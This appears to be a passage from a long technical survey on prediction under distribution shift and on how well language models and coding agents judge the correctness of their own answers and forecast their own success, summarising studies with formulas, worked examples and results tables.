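Exchangeability fails when the new data come from a different source. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore the guarantee when only the inputs have changed. Each old example gets a weight equal to how much more common its input $x$ is in the new data than in the old:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

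The threshold is then the lowest score such that examples scoring at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight. The new input's weight counts towards the total as if its score were infinite, so a very unusual input can make the procedure list every label.

One experiment used 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wings and was repeated 5,000 times with different splits of the data. With a target coverage of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90.2% on unshifted data and 82.2% when the mix of inputs changed. Reweighting raised coverage on the shifted data to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated from unlabelled inputs.

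Reweighting makes the labelled sample less informative. A common estimate of its effective size is

$$\hat n = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

Suppose a hospital has labelled cases from 80 younger and 20 older patients, but 80% of its new patients are in the older group. The weights are 0.25 for younger patients and 4 for older ones, so the 100 cases have an effective sample size of about 31.

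The method also needs every kind of new input to have some chance of appearing in the old data. If a hospital with records only of adults starts to treat newborns, it has no newborn records to reweight. Estimating the weights can also introduce error, especially with many input features. In the wing experiment, one way of estimating them gave infinite weights in about 2% of cases until the researchers capped them.

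Reweighting does nothing when doctors lower the cutoff for high blood pressure, because the readings don't change, so every weight is 1. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar correction for label shift, but that correction requires a different assumption about what has stayed the same.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the new distribution must also not depend on which labelled examples were drawn. A laboratory that uses a model's predictions to choose which molecules to test next breaks this condition and needs different weights.

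### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

Conformal prediction works with any model. Other guarantees apply only to learners designed to abstain whenever the data don't determine the answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly crosses a road network and wants the cheapest route. Each road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. After one trip, the agent could pick weights that fit the costs it has seen but predict a cost of 14 for an untried route and 13 for the familiar one. It would then keep taking the familiar route and never discover that the other costs 12.

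A more careful agent works out which costs it can deduce from the data. If a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1, then a road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, whatever the weights are. A road with features (0, 0, 1) could still have any cost, so the agent should answer "I don't know" and try the road.

In "knows what it knows" learning, an opponent may choose every input. The learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", in which case it observes the outcome. A single inaccurate answer counts as failure, and the learner must keep the probability of failure below a chosen limit. It must also limit how often it says "I don't know", since otherwise it could give that response to every input.

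If there are finitely many possible rules and no noise, the learner can keep a list of all the rules that fit the data so far. It answers when they all agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", sees the correct answer, and removes the rules that were wrong, of which there is always at least one. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one customer starts fights whenever he is present, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is also there. With ten customers there are 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the learner outputs "I don't know" at most 89 times before it can predict every fight. A learner that memorised the outcome for each possible group of customers could output it 1,024 times.

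A learner that must never make a mistake can end up answering "I don't know" very often. Suppose an alarm sounds only when every switch in some unknown subset of 40 is on. A learner that predicts "no alarm" when the answer is uncertain makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may have to output "I don't know" on the order of $2^{20}$ times, or about a million. Noise also increases the number of these answers. To estimate a coin's chance of heads to within 5 percentage points with 95% certainty, the algorithm that Li and colleagues describe outputs "I don't know" about 740 times.

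### Answering only where every possible rule agrees

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) applies the same principle to a classifier that learns from one batch of labelled examples and gets no feedback afterwards. Suppose doctors call blood pressure "high" above some fixed line, and a learner has to find the line from labelled patients. If the highest "normal" reading is 138 and the lowest "high" reading is 143, the line could be anywhere between them. The learner answers "normal" up to 138 and "high" from 143, and abstains in between. With only five labelled patients, the two readings might be 118 and 161. The learner would then abstain much more often, but would still never make a mistake.

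No other strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more inputs. If a learner answers where two possible rules disagree, the true rule could be the one that contradicts it. For a finite set of $|F|$ rules and $m$ labelled examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \frac{1}{m}\Bigl(|F|\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Bigr)$$

With 100 possible rules and 1,000 examples, the classifier answers at least 92.8% of inputs, with 95% probability.

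For infinite sets of rules, there may be no such guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe points on two facing arcs, separated by an unknown straight line. However many labelled points the learner has, for almost any new point, some line that fits them all puts it on the wrong side, so the learner must abstain on almost all new points. This arrangement is a worst case, and they prove that coverage approaches 100% as the sample grows when the data come from a mixture of normal distributions.

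A learner can apply the strategy to straight-line rules without listing them. It adds the new point to the labelled data, first with one label and then with the other, and checks each time whether a line can still separate the two groups. It abstains if both labels are possible, without using a confidence threshold.

These learners come closest to detecting individual errors, because they abstain on every input where an error is possible and are right on all the others. However, a guess on one of those inputs would not necessarily have been wrong. For example, if the true line is 140, "normal" would be the right answer for a reading of 139.

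The guarantee also holds when the inputs change. If all the possible rules agree on a reading, the answer is right no matter how common such readings are, although the learner may abstain more often on new patients.

### When none of the possible rules is true

All of this depends on the true rule being among those the learner considers. Suppose doctors draw the line for high blood pressure at 140 for most patients but at 130 for diabetics, and the labelled sample included no diabetics. A diabetic with a reading of 135 has high blood pressure, but every line between 138 and 143 classes that reading as normal, so the learner gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

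If the sample had happened to include that diabetic, no single line would have fitted all the labels, which would have revealed the problem. The list-keeping algorithm of Li and colleagues likewise detects a false assumption if it crosses off every rule, but its answers can be wrong before then. They left open how to adapt their framework to cases where the true rule may be outside the set.

*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) shows that a classifier trained on one batch of data can match the best rule in its set if it is allowed to abstain. This holds even if no rule in the set is always correct. Under certain conditions, the classifier also abstains less and less as the data grow. But if the best rule makes many errors, a classifier that matches it can still make them too.

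Considering more rules makes it more likely that the true one is included, but also more likely that the rules disagree. A large neural network can fit the same training data in a great many ways, so a system that answers only when all of them agree might answer few inputs. An ensemble of ten networks checks only ten of those ways, so agreement among them doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

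### Testing the new data before accepting a model

A learner can decide whether to accept a whole batch of new data instead of deciding on each input separately. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies learners that receive labelled training data and unlabelled new data, then either reject the new data or accept it and return a classifier. If the learner accepts, the classifier must, with high probability, have a low error rate on the new data. The learner must also accept, with high probability, when the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, so it can't meet the requirements by always rejecting.

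In the blood-pressure example, the learner can count how many new readings fall between 138 and 143. If only 2% do, any line that fits the training data is wrong on at most 2% of the new patients, so the learner can accept. If 40% do, it should reject.

With many input features, this count can require too many labelled examples, so Klivans and colleagues also compare averages, variances and more complex statistics of the old and new inputs. If enough of these match, any simple polynomial that predicts well on the old data also predicts well on the new data. This method works for some common types of rule, including decision trees, but the theorems assume the training inputs follow a simple known distribution, such as the normal distribution. For some other types of rule, any such learner needs time that grows exponentially with the number of features, even though ordinary learning is much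 faster.

Klivans and colleagues avoid the general limit that Garg and colleagues proved for label-free accuracy estimates by allowing the learner to reject and, in the simplest case, by assuming that one rule in the set is right for both the old and the new data. Without that assumption, the guarantee depends on the smallest total error that any single rule $f$ in the set can achieve:

$$\lambda = \min_f \bigl[\text{error}_{\text{old}}(f) + \text{error}_{\text{new}}(f)\bigr]$$

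Suppose 15% of patients have readings between 130 and 140 when doctors lower the cutoff from 140 to 130. Any single cutoff misclassifies each of these patients under either the old definition or the new one, so $\lambda$ is 0.15. The readings haven't changed, so the learner accepts the new data, and a classifier that keeps the old cutoff is wrong on 15% of patients. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid an error of the order of $\lambda$. Measuring $\lambda$ requires labels from the new data.

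Even when the assumption holds, acceptance limits only the error rate for the whole batch. Klivans and colleagues compare their approach with PQ learning, in which the learner must also identify where in the new data its answers can be trusted. That would be more useful for individual decisions, but researchers believe it takes too long to compute even for some simple types of rule.

### How many new labels a guarantee for every class needs

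A model can have a low average error rate and still miss nearly every case of a rare disease. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study what it takes to get 90% conformal coverage for each class (each possible true label) separately after the data change.

Unlabelled data aren't enough in general to keep the guarantee and make the sets useful. Suppose a new scanner produces some blurred images, which could all be tumours or all be healthy. The sets for these images must usually include "tumour" if they are tumours, but including it only makes the sets larger if they are healthy. Without labelled data, any procedure gives the same sets in both cases, so it either misses tumours in the first case or lists unnecessary labels in the second. Listing every label always keeps the guarantee, so labelled data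 are needed only to make the sets useful.

Han and colleagues measured the problem on real shifts, using only labels from the old data. The table shows the results with one threshold for all classes, followed by those with a separate threshold for each class:

| Shift | Average coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 88.1% → 88.1% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
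| Human actions, another dataset | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0% → 0.1% | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 83.8% → 82.4% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Clip art to photographs | 98.1% → 97.4% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs | 97.2% → 94.5% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

Average coverage was well above the 90% target for both shifts to photographs, but one class in each had much lower coverage (19.2% in one shift and 45.6% in the other). Separate thresholds usually helped the worst class. For sketches, however, they lowered average coverage across the weakest tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0% and nearly tripled the size of the sets. The old thresholds alone did not show in advance whether separate ones would help.

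With labels from the new data, Han and colleagues can guarantee the target for all $K$ classes at once. For each class, they choose a threshold high enough that it is very unlikely to be too low. A small sample can't provide one. If all $m$ labelled scores for a class happen to fall among the lowest 90% of that class's scores, then even the highest of them is too low, and this has a probability of $0.9^m$. To be 95% sure about all classes together, their method allows each class a risk of $0.05/(2K)$, so it needs

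$$0.9^m \le \frac{0.05}{2K}$$

For 60 classes, $m$ must be at least 74, or 4,440 labels in total. If a class has fewer than 74 labels, the method includes that class in every set. The sets are still large just above this minimum. With 79 labels per class, they were 4.4 times as large as sets based on ordinary thresholds from new labels, which don't come with the same guarantee, and with 149 they were 2.25 times as large.

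To get every threshold within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its ideal value, the total number of labels must grow in proportion to

$$\frac{K \log K}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Halving the permitted distance therefore takes four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate in general, even with unlimited unlabelled data. The model's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so equally precise thresholds take no more labels for a weak model than for a strong one, although the weak model's sets will usually be larger.

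These counts rely on someone being able to find enough examples of every class. If a disease affects 1% of patients and the hospital labels patients at random, it must label about 7,400 of them to expect 74 with the disease.

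## Are weaker language models worse at knowing when they are wrong?

People ask language models about almost anything, so they rarely have labelled examples of the questions they ask and have to rely on the model's own confidence in each answer. Whether a weaker model's confidence is less trustworthy depends partly on whether we measure calibration or discrimination.

### Asking a model whether its answer is true

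In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four models ranging from 0.8 billion to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model first answered a question. They then showed the model the question and its answer in a second prompt and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model gave to "(A)" is called P(True).

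With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding worked examples improved calibration more than AUROC. For questions with short answers, showing the model several other answers it had given to the same question also helped.

Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better at judging their own answers on almost every task, but also that models of every size could judge smaller models' answers more easily. A smaller model is therefore a worse judge, but more of its own mistakes are obvious. Any comparison of how well models detect their own errors mixes these two effects, and either could be larger.

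Some measures also make weak models look better than they are. On programming problems, the Brier score did not improve with model size, because the small models' solutions were almost always wrong. A model that solves 2% of problems and gives every solution a P(True) of 0.02 has an excellent Brier score of 0.02, but its identical scores can't distinguish wrong solutions from correct ones.

Larger models were also better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. But across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration, so doing badly on a task did not in itself make a model's confidence misleading.

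The paper's other measure, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, which the model estimates without seeing any particular answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output to predict what share would be right. They then tested the largest model on other tasks and compared it with a version trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming.

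| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

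Training on trivia transferred well to arithmetic but poorly to the other tasks, though transfer improved with model size. On story completion, the model gave every question a low probability of being answered correctly, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. A model that assesses itself poorly on a new task may therefore be underconfident rather than overconfident.

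### Do code models show a Dunning–Kruger effect?

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) claims that weaker models overestimate themselves more, as Kruger and Dunning claimed less skilled people do. Six models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. The gap between average confidence and accuracy was larger for weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, than for GPT-4o. It was also larger on languages where the models scored poorly, such as COBOL and Prolog, than on Python and JavaScript.

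Suppose two models are both 80% confident in every answer, but one is right 40% of the time and the other 75%. Their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 40 and 5 points, respectively, but because it is the same for every answer, it can't distinguish either model's errors from its right answers. A weaker model can even be better at detecting its own errors, as in the stock-market example.

The study's main results don't measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so they can't show that weaker models are worse at this. They do show that a model's confidence falls less than its accuracy when it switches from a common programming language to a rare one. A programmer who used average confidence to estimate how well a model knows COBOL would therefore overestimate its ability.

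The researchers also asked the models which of two questions they were more confident about, and turned these choices into scores with a rating system like the one used in chess. These scores only rank the questions by confidence. A model that was sure of every answer would still have to pick one question from each pair, so subtracting its accuracy from these scores does not measure overconfidence.

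The statistical tests add little evidence of a Dunning–Kruger effect. The paper defines overestimation as the stated confidence minus the score from the paired choices, and correlates it with accuracy. The correlation is 0.775, so overestimation rises with accuracy, the opposite of a Dunning–Kruger effect. The paper gives identical figures for the comparisons across languages and across models, including a p-value (the chance of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relation) of about 0.00000002. That p-value is consistent with a sample of 37 languages, but with six models the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.07. The follow-up tests with personas, reworded prompts and specially trained models use the same definition of overestimation, so they don't strengthen the case.

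### Four small models and a faulty scorer

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, did measure discrimination. He gave four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 8,000 factual questions at seven sampling temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. As in his earlier study, confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer. The table shows the results on trivia questions at a temperature of 1, first with the original automatic scorer and then with a corrected one:

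| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% → 47.8% | 0.839 → 0.847 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% → 56.0% | 0.855 → 0.792 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% → 58.4% | 0.831 → 0.833 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% → 62.7% | 0.747 → 0.760 |

After the correction, the most accurate model, Gemma-2, has the lowest AUROC, and the least accurate model has the highest. If a user could abstain and kept only the most confident half of each model's answers, Llama-3-Instruct would get 82.8% right and Gemma-2 80.1%, even though Gemma-2 is more accurate over all the questions.

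That does not show that weaker models are generally better at detecting their errors, because four models ranked at random would produce a correlation this negative one time in six. On a second set of questions, taken from Google searches, the correlation was zero and Mistral's confidence was the least informative. All four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology. Gemma-2's confidence removed more than three times as much of the uncertainty about its answers on popular culture as on science.

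The first two versions of the paper made a much stronger claim. With the original scorer, ranking the four models by accuracy gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. The scorer compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and allowed small differences in spelling, but it often rejected a right answer inside a longer sentence. The models differed in how often they wrote full sentences. When people checked 1,200 answers by hand, they found that the scorer had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli corrected the scorer to accept any answer that contains an accepted one, and withdrew the claim.

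A scorer that rejects right answers because of their format can make a model look both weaker and better at detecting its errors than it is. For example, suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are right, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are full sentences. The model gives short answers a confidence of 0.9 and sentences 0.6. Its confidence is unrelated to correctness, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the scorer marks every sentence wrong, only the 40 short right answers count as right, all with a confidence of 0.9. The other 60 count as wrong, and 50 of them have a confidence of 0.6. Measured accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, while measured AUROC rises to 0.92.

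Scoring errors can also make models look overconfident. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions and checked by hand every answer that the scorer had marked wrong. Seven of those answers were right, and the researchers dropped one question whose answer was disputed. After these corrections, accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet, and both models looked considerably better calibrated. The researchers did not check the answers marked right in the same way, so some scoring errors may remain.

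In a further check, 18.4% of the answers that Cacioli's corrected scorer still rejected were right, and this share varied by a factor of 2.4 between models. Small differences in AUROC between models are therefore unreliable, and a study that compares models should check its scorer on each one.

The correction also qualifies the finding on sampling temperature in Cacioli's earlier study, which shared much of this data. Accuracy still fell as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1, but confidence became much more informative only in Llama-3-Base. In the other three models, it was about as informative as before.

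### Larger models and longer reasoning

All four of those models are small. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six larger or newer ones on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked each for a confidence from 0 to 100:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.88 | 8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 0.79 | 15% |
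| Llama-4-Maverick | 76% | 0.84 | 11% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 72% | 0.80 | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 68% | 0.74 | 17% |

Here the most accurate model was the best at both calibration and discrimination, and the least accurate was the worst. In the Qwen3 and Llama 4 families, the larger model also did better on both measures. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly lower AUROC than the less accurate Llama-4-Scout.

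Gemini's figures are inconsistent, however. It gave 68% of its answers a confidence of 100, and 79% of those were right. Its overall accuracy was 78%, so about 76% of its remaining answers must have been right. Even if its confidence ranked those remaining answers perfectly, its AUROC across all answers could not exceed about 0.57. Averaging over three sets of questions can distort such figures, but it seems unlikely to explain the reported 0.79. The AUROC column therefore needs independent confirmation before it can be used as evidence of a trend with model size.

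The models often repeat a few round numbers, which is a problem in itself because answers given the same confidence can't be ranked. In every model, the three most common values made up at least 78% of all confidence reports. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 gave better results than one from 0 to 100, but they judged this by the M-ratio, which they calculated from how confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli objects to this method because both halves of the ratio then come from the same data. He had used the method himself in an earlier version of his paper, and replacing it reversed his ranking of the models.

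A larger model can also look better calibrated just because its answers are closer to the truth. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Each model gave an estimate and a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. The ranges contained the true figure between 9% and 44% of the time.

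Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, and those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. But Opus's typical error was about 23% of the true value, and Haiku's about 91%. If two models give equally wide ranges, the ranges of the model with smaller errors will contain the true value more often, even if neither model can tell which of its estimates are bad. The same arithmetic applies to the code models.

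The researchers also let nine of the models reason for longer before answering. This made the ranges wider relative to the estimates, but the ranges did not contain the truth significantly more often, and the estimates did not consistently become more accurate. But conformal prediction, which used 30% of each model's answers to calculate how much to widen that model's ranges, brought the share of ranges containing the truth close to 95% for most models and kinds of question.

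### Training that improves answers and harms confidence

Size is not the only way to make a model more accurate. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after this instruction tuning on multiple-choice questions. Confidence here is the probability that a model gives to each of the four options:

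| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 6.6% → 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 5.7% → 10.9% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 4.3% → 24.2% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 4.0% → 13.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 6.2% → 42.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 10.3% → 24.5% |

After tuning, all six models were more accurate but much worse calibrated, and in each family the smaller model's calibration worsened more. Before tuning, weaker models were not generally worse calibrated. For example, the small Gemma answered only half the questions correctly but had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the large one. The poor calibration of small chat models therefore seems to come from how they react to tuning rather than from their lack of knowledge.

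Earlier research cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues may explain the damage. Some of the training uses a second model to score answers, and this model tends to score confident answers higher whether or not they are right. Kadavath and colleagues found similar miscalibration in 2022, and using a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on several tests. When this correction works, the problem is mostly the level of confidence.

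The conversation format adds to the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the tuned models a question and one of its four options as the answer, placing that answer either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared in their own reply. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 when the model chose from phrases such as "somewhat high".

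Smaller models did not consistently show more of this bias. The small model in each family was more biased when confidence was measured by P(True), but the large Qwen3 and Gemma models were more biased when it was measured by stated percentage. The researchers suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for its confidence, which lowered ECE in nearly every case. They measured ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC, so it is unclear whether this method helps a user find the wrong answers.

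### Frontier models on very hard questions

The most often quoted figures about the newest models come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. Models state a confidence with each answer, and the leaderboard reports a calibration error. Unlike ECE, this measure squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers before averaging, then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

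A model that always stated 100% would have a calibration error equal to its error rate. The last column shows this figure, which falls as accuracy rises even though the model's confidence never changes. The last two rows are the two most accurate entries after an update in September 2026, and the others are models that were on the leaderboard by May:

| Entry | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
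|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 96 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second place | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| First place | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

The best models are now much better calibrated than the weakest ones, but a large part of the improvement comes from accuracy alone. In August 2025, the most accurate entry on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50. The current leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is more than twice as accurate, but its calibration error is only 11 points lower. That is only 3 points lower than if it had claimed certainty every time. The entry in second place has almost the same accuracy but a calibration error of 20, so models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration.

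None of these figures measures discrimination. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined o3, whose calibration error of 34 was far below the 83 of its predecessor, o1. Replacing o3's confidence scores with random numbers between 0 and 100 gave an error of 36, and a plot of accuracy against confidence showed no strong relation. The model had lowered its average confidence by spreading its scores over the whole scale, which is enough to reduce calibration error on a test where most answers are wrong.

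The test also exaggerates overconfidence because its organisers accepted questions only if several leading models of the time had failed them. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. If the organisers keep only those 100, the model's confidence on the test is 90% and its accuracy is zero. This most affects the models the organisers used for screening, but it also affects newer models that make similar mistakes.

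The same kind of confidence can look very good on easier questions. In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues measured an ECE of 2.9% for DeepSeek Flash and 4.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 on their trivia questions. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude, but the models made only nine and eight errors, respectively. If DeepSeek had been more confident in one of its errors than in all of its right answers, instead of less confident, its AUROC would have been 0.11 lower.

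They also asked each model the same question three more times and counted how often the answers agreed. Agreement was a much weaker signal, with an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors all three times, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. A model's repeated answers can agree because they come from the same misconception, just as two networks can agree because they learned the same wrong rule.

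Much of the contrast between the two kinds of test arises because the models' confidence varies less than their accuracy. A model that is nearly always confident will be well calibrated on any test where it is nearly always right. Han and colleagues also gave the models simple maths problems. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, o1's accuracy was 88 points lower than on those problems, while its average confidence was 7 points lower. For o3, accuracy was 76 points lower and average confidence was 29 points lower.

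A model's stated confidence also depends on the prompt. When Han and colleagues told o3 to explain its confidence on the simple problems, its calibration error fell from 24 to 9 with almost no change in accuracy, although it still gave no explanation. In Meyer and colleagues' tests, rewording the request moved the stated confidence across a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of answers. The prompt can therefore affect comparisons between models.

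### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a model to state better confidence. The reward that Wang and colleagues used on Qwen3-8B, described earlier, improved calibration but not discrimination. It gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts a penalty, the squared gap between that result and the stated confidence $c$. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the average penalty is

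$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The penalty is smallest when $c = p$, so the model does best by stating the true probability.

The formula rewards both better calibration and better discrimination. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.95. Its average reward is −0.14. If it learns to state 0.4 every time, the reward rises to 0.16, although it still can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it learned to state 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the reward would be 0.40. More than half of the possible gain therefore comes from lowering the average confidence, which is much easier to learn than discrimination.

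Training for P(IK) did produce good discrimination. On trivia, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was also very well calibrated. One difference is that Kadavath and colleagues gave their model a target for every question, including those it nearly always got wrong, whereas Wang and colleagues' model first had to produce a low confidence by chance. Meyer and colleagues describe a newer method, ORCE, that trains confidence separately from the answer and directly optimizes for ranking right answers above wrong ones.

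Training of this kind is reliable only near the tasks it covers. Training the P(IK) model on four tasks instead of one raised its AUROC on maths word problems, which neither set of tasks included, from 0.624 to 0.752. It also changed the model from mostly underconfident on those problems to overconfident, so a developer who added the extra tasks would still need labelled maths problems to calibrate its confidence.

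## Can language models predict whether they will succeed at a task?

Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to estimate, before answering, whether it knew the answer. This estimate, called P(IK), mostly concerned questions with short answers. Forecasts matter more for long tasks, because an agent (a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor) can spend fifteen minutes on a software bug and still fail. With a reliable forecast, its user could give the job to a person or a stronger model instead.

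A forecast can be accurate without the model knowing much about itself. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, measured how accurately 27 open models answered 11 kinds of question about images, such as counting objects or reading charts. They split the accuracy of model $m$ on kind $k$ into parts:

$$\text{accuracy}_{mk} = \text{average} + \text{level}_m + \text{ease}_k + \text{remainder}_{mk}$$

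How easy each kind of task is for all models accounted for 44% of the variation, and each model's overall level accounted for 36%. The remaining 20% came mostly from strengths and weaknesses particular to each model. These were typically about 6.5 percentage points, compared with the 1.6 that chance alone would produce, so learning them could help a model predict its own success. But a forecaster who knew only the model's overall level and which kinds of task are generally easy would already do well.

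### Python problems and paid contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, then had them attempt the problems separately. They turned off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve a problem before giving its forecast.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve (an AUROC above 0.5). Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed to have a higher AUROC. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, and those two families showed no trend with capability. An AUROC above 0.5 doesn't show that a model can assess its own abilities, because the score could come from identifying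 problems that are harder for every model.

In a second experiment, the models received nine contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. Solving a problem earned $1 and failing cost $1. Barkan and colleagues chose the problems so that a model could solve about half of them, and each model saw the results of the contracts it had accepted.

All the models stayed overconfident on average, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 went on accepting almost as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve. To see how it could earn more without better forecasts, consider the expected profit per contract:

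$$\text{profit} = \tfrac12\bigl[P(\text{accept} \mid \text{can solve}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{cannot})\bigr]$$

Suppose a model's forecasts have an AUROC of 0.64 and follow normal distributions. If it accepts 99% of the contracts it can fulfil, it also accepts about 97% of those it can't, and earns about 1 cent per contract. If it is stricter and accepts 60% of the contracts it can fulfil and 40% of those it can't, it earns 10 cents per contract. Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious with experience, which let it profit from its existing ability to tell the two kinds of contract apart.

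More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, so overconfidence was the main cause of their bad decisions.

### Forecasts during the work

For longer tasks, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three coding agents 100 software problems that required changes to about four files each. A second copy of the same model estimated the agent's chance of success at several stages. Before the work began, it could read the existing code but not run it. During the work, it saw the agent's steps so far, and afterwards it saw the proposed changes. The table gives the average forecast, with the AUROC in brackets:

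| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
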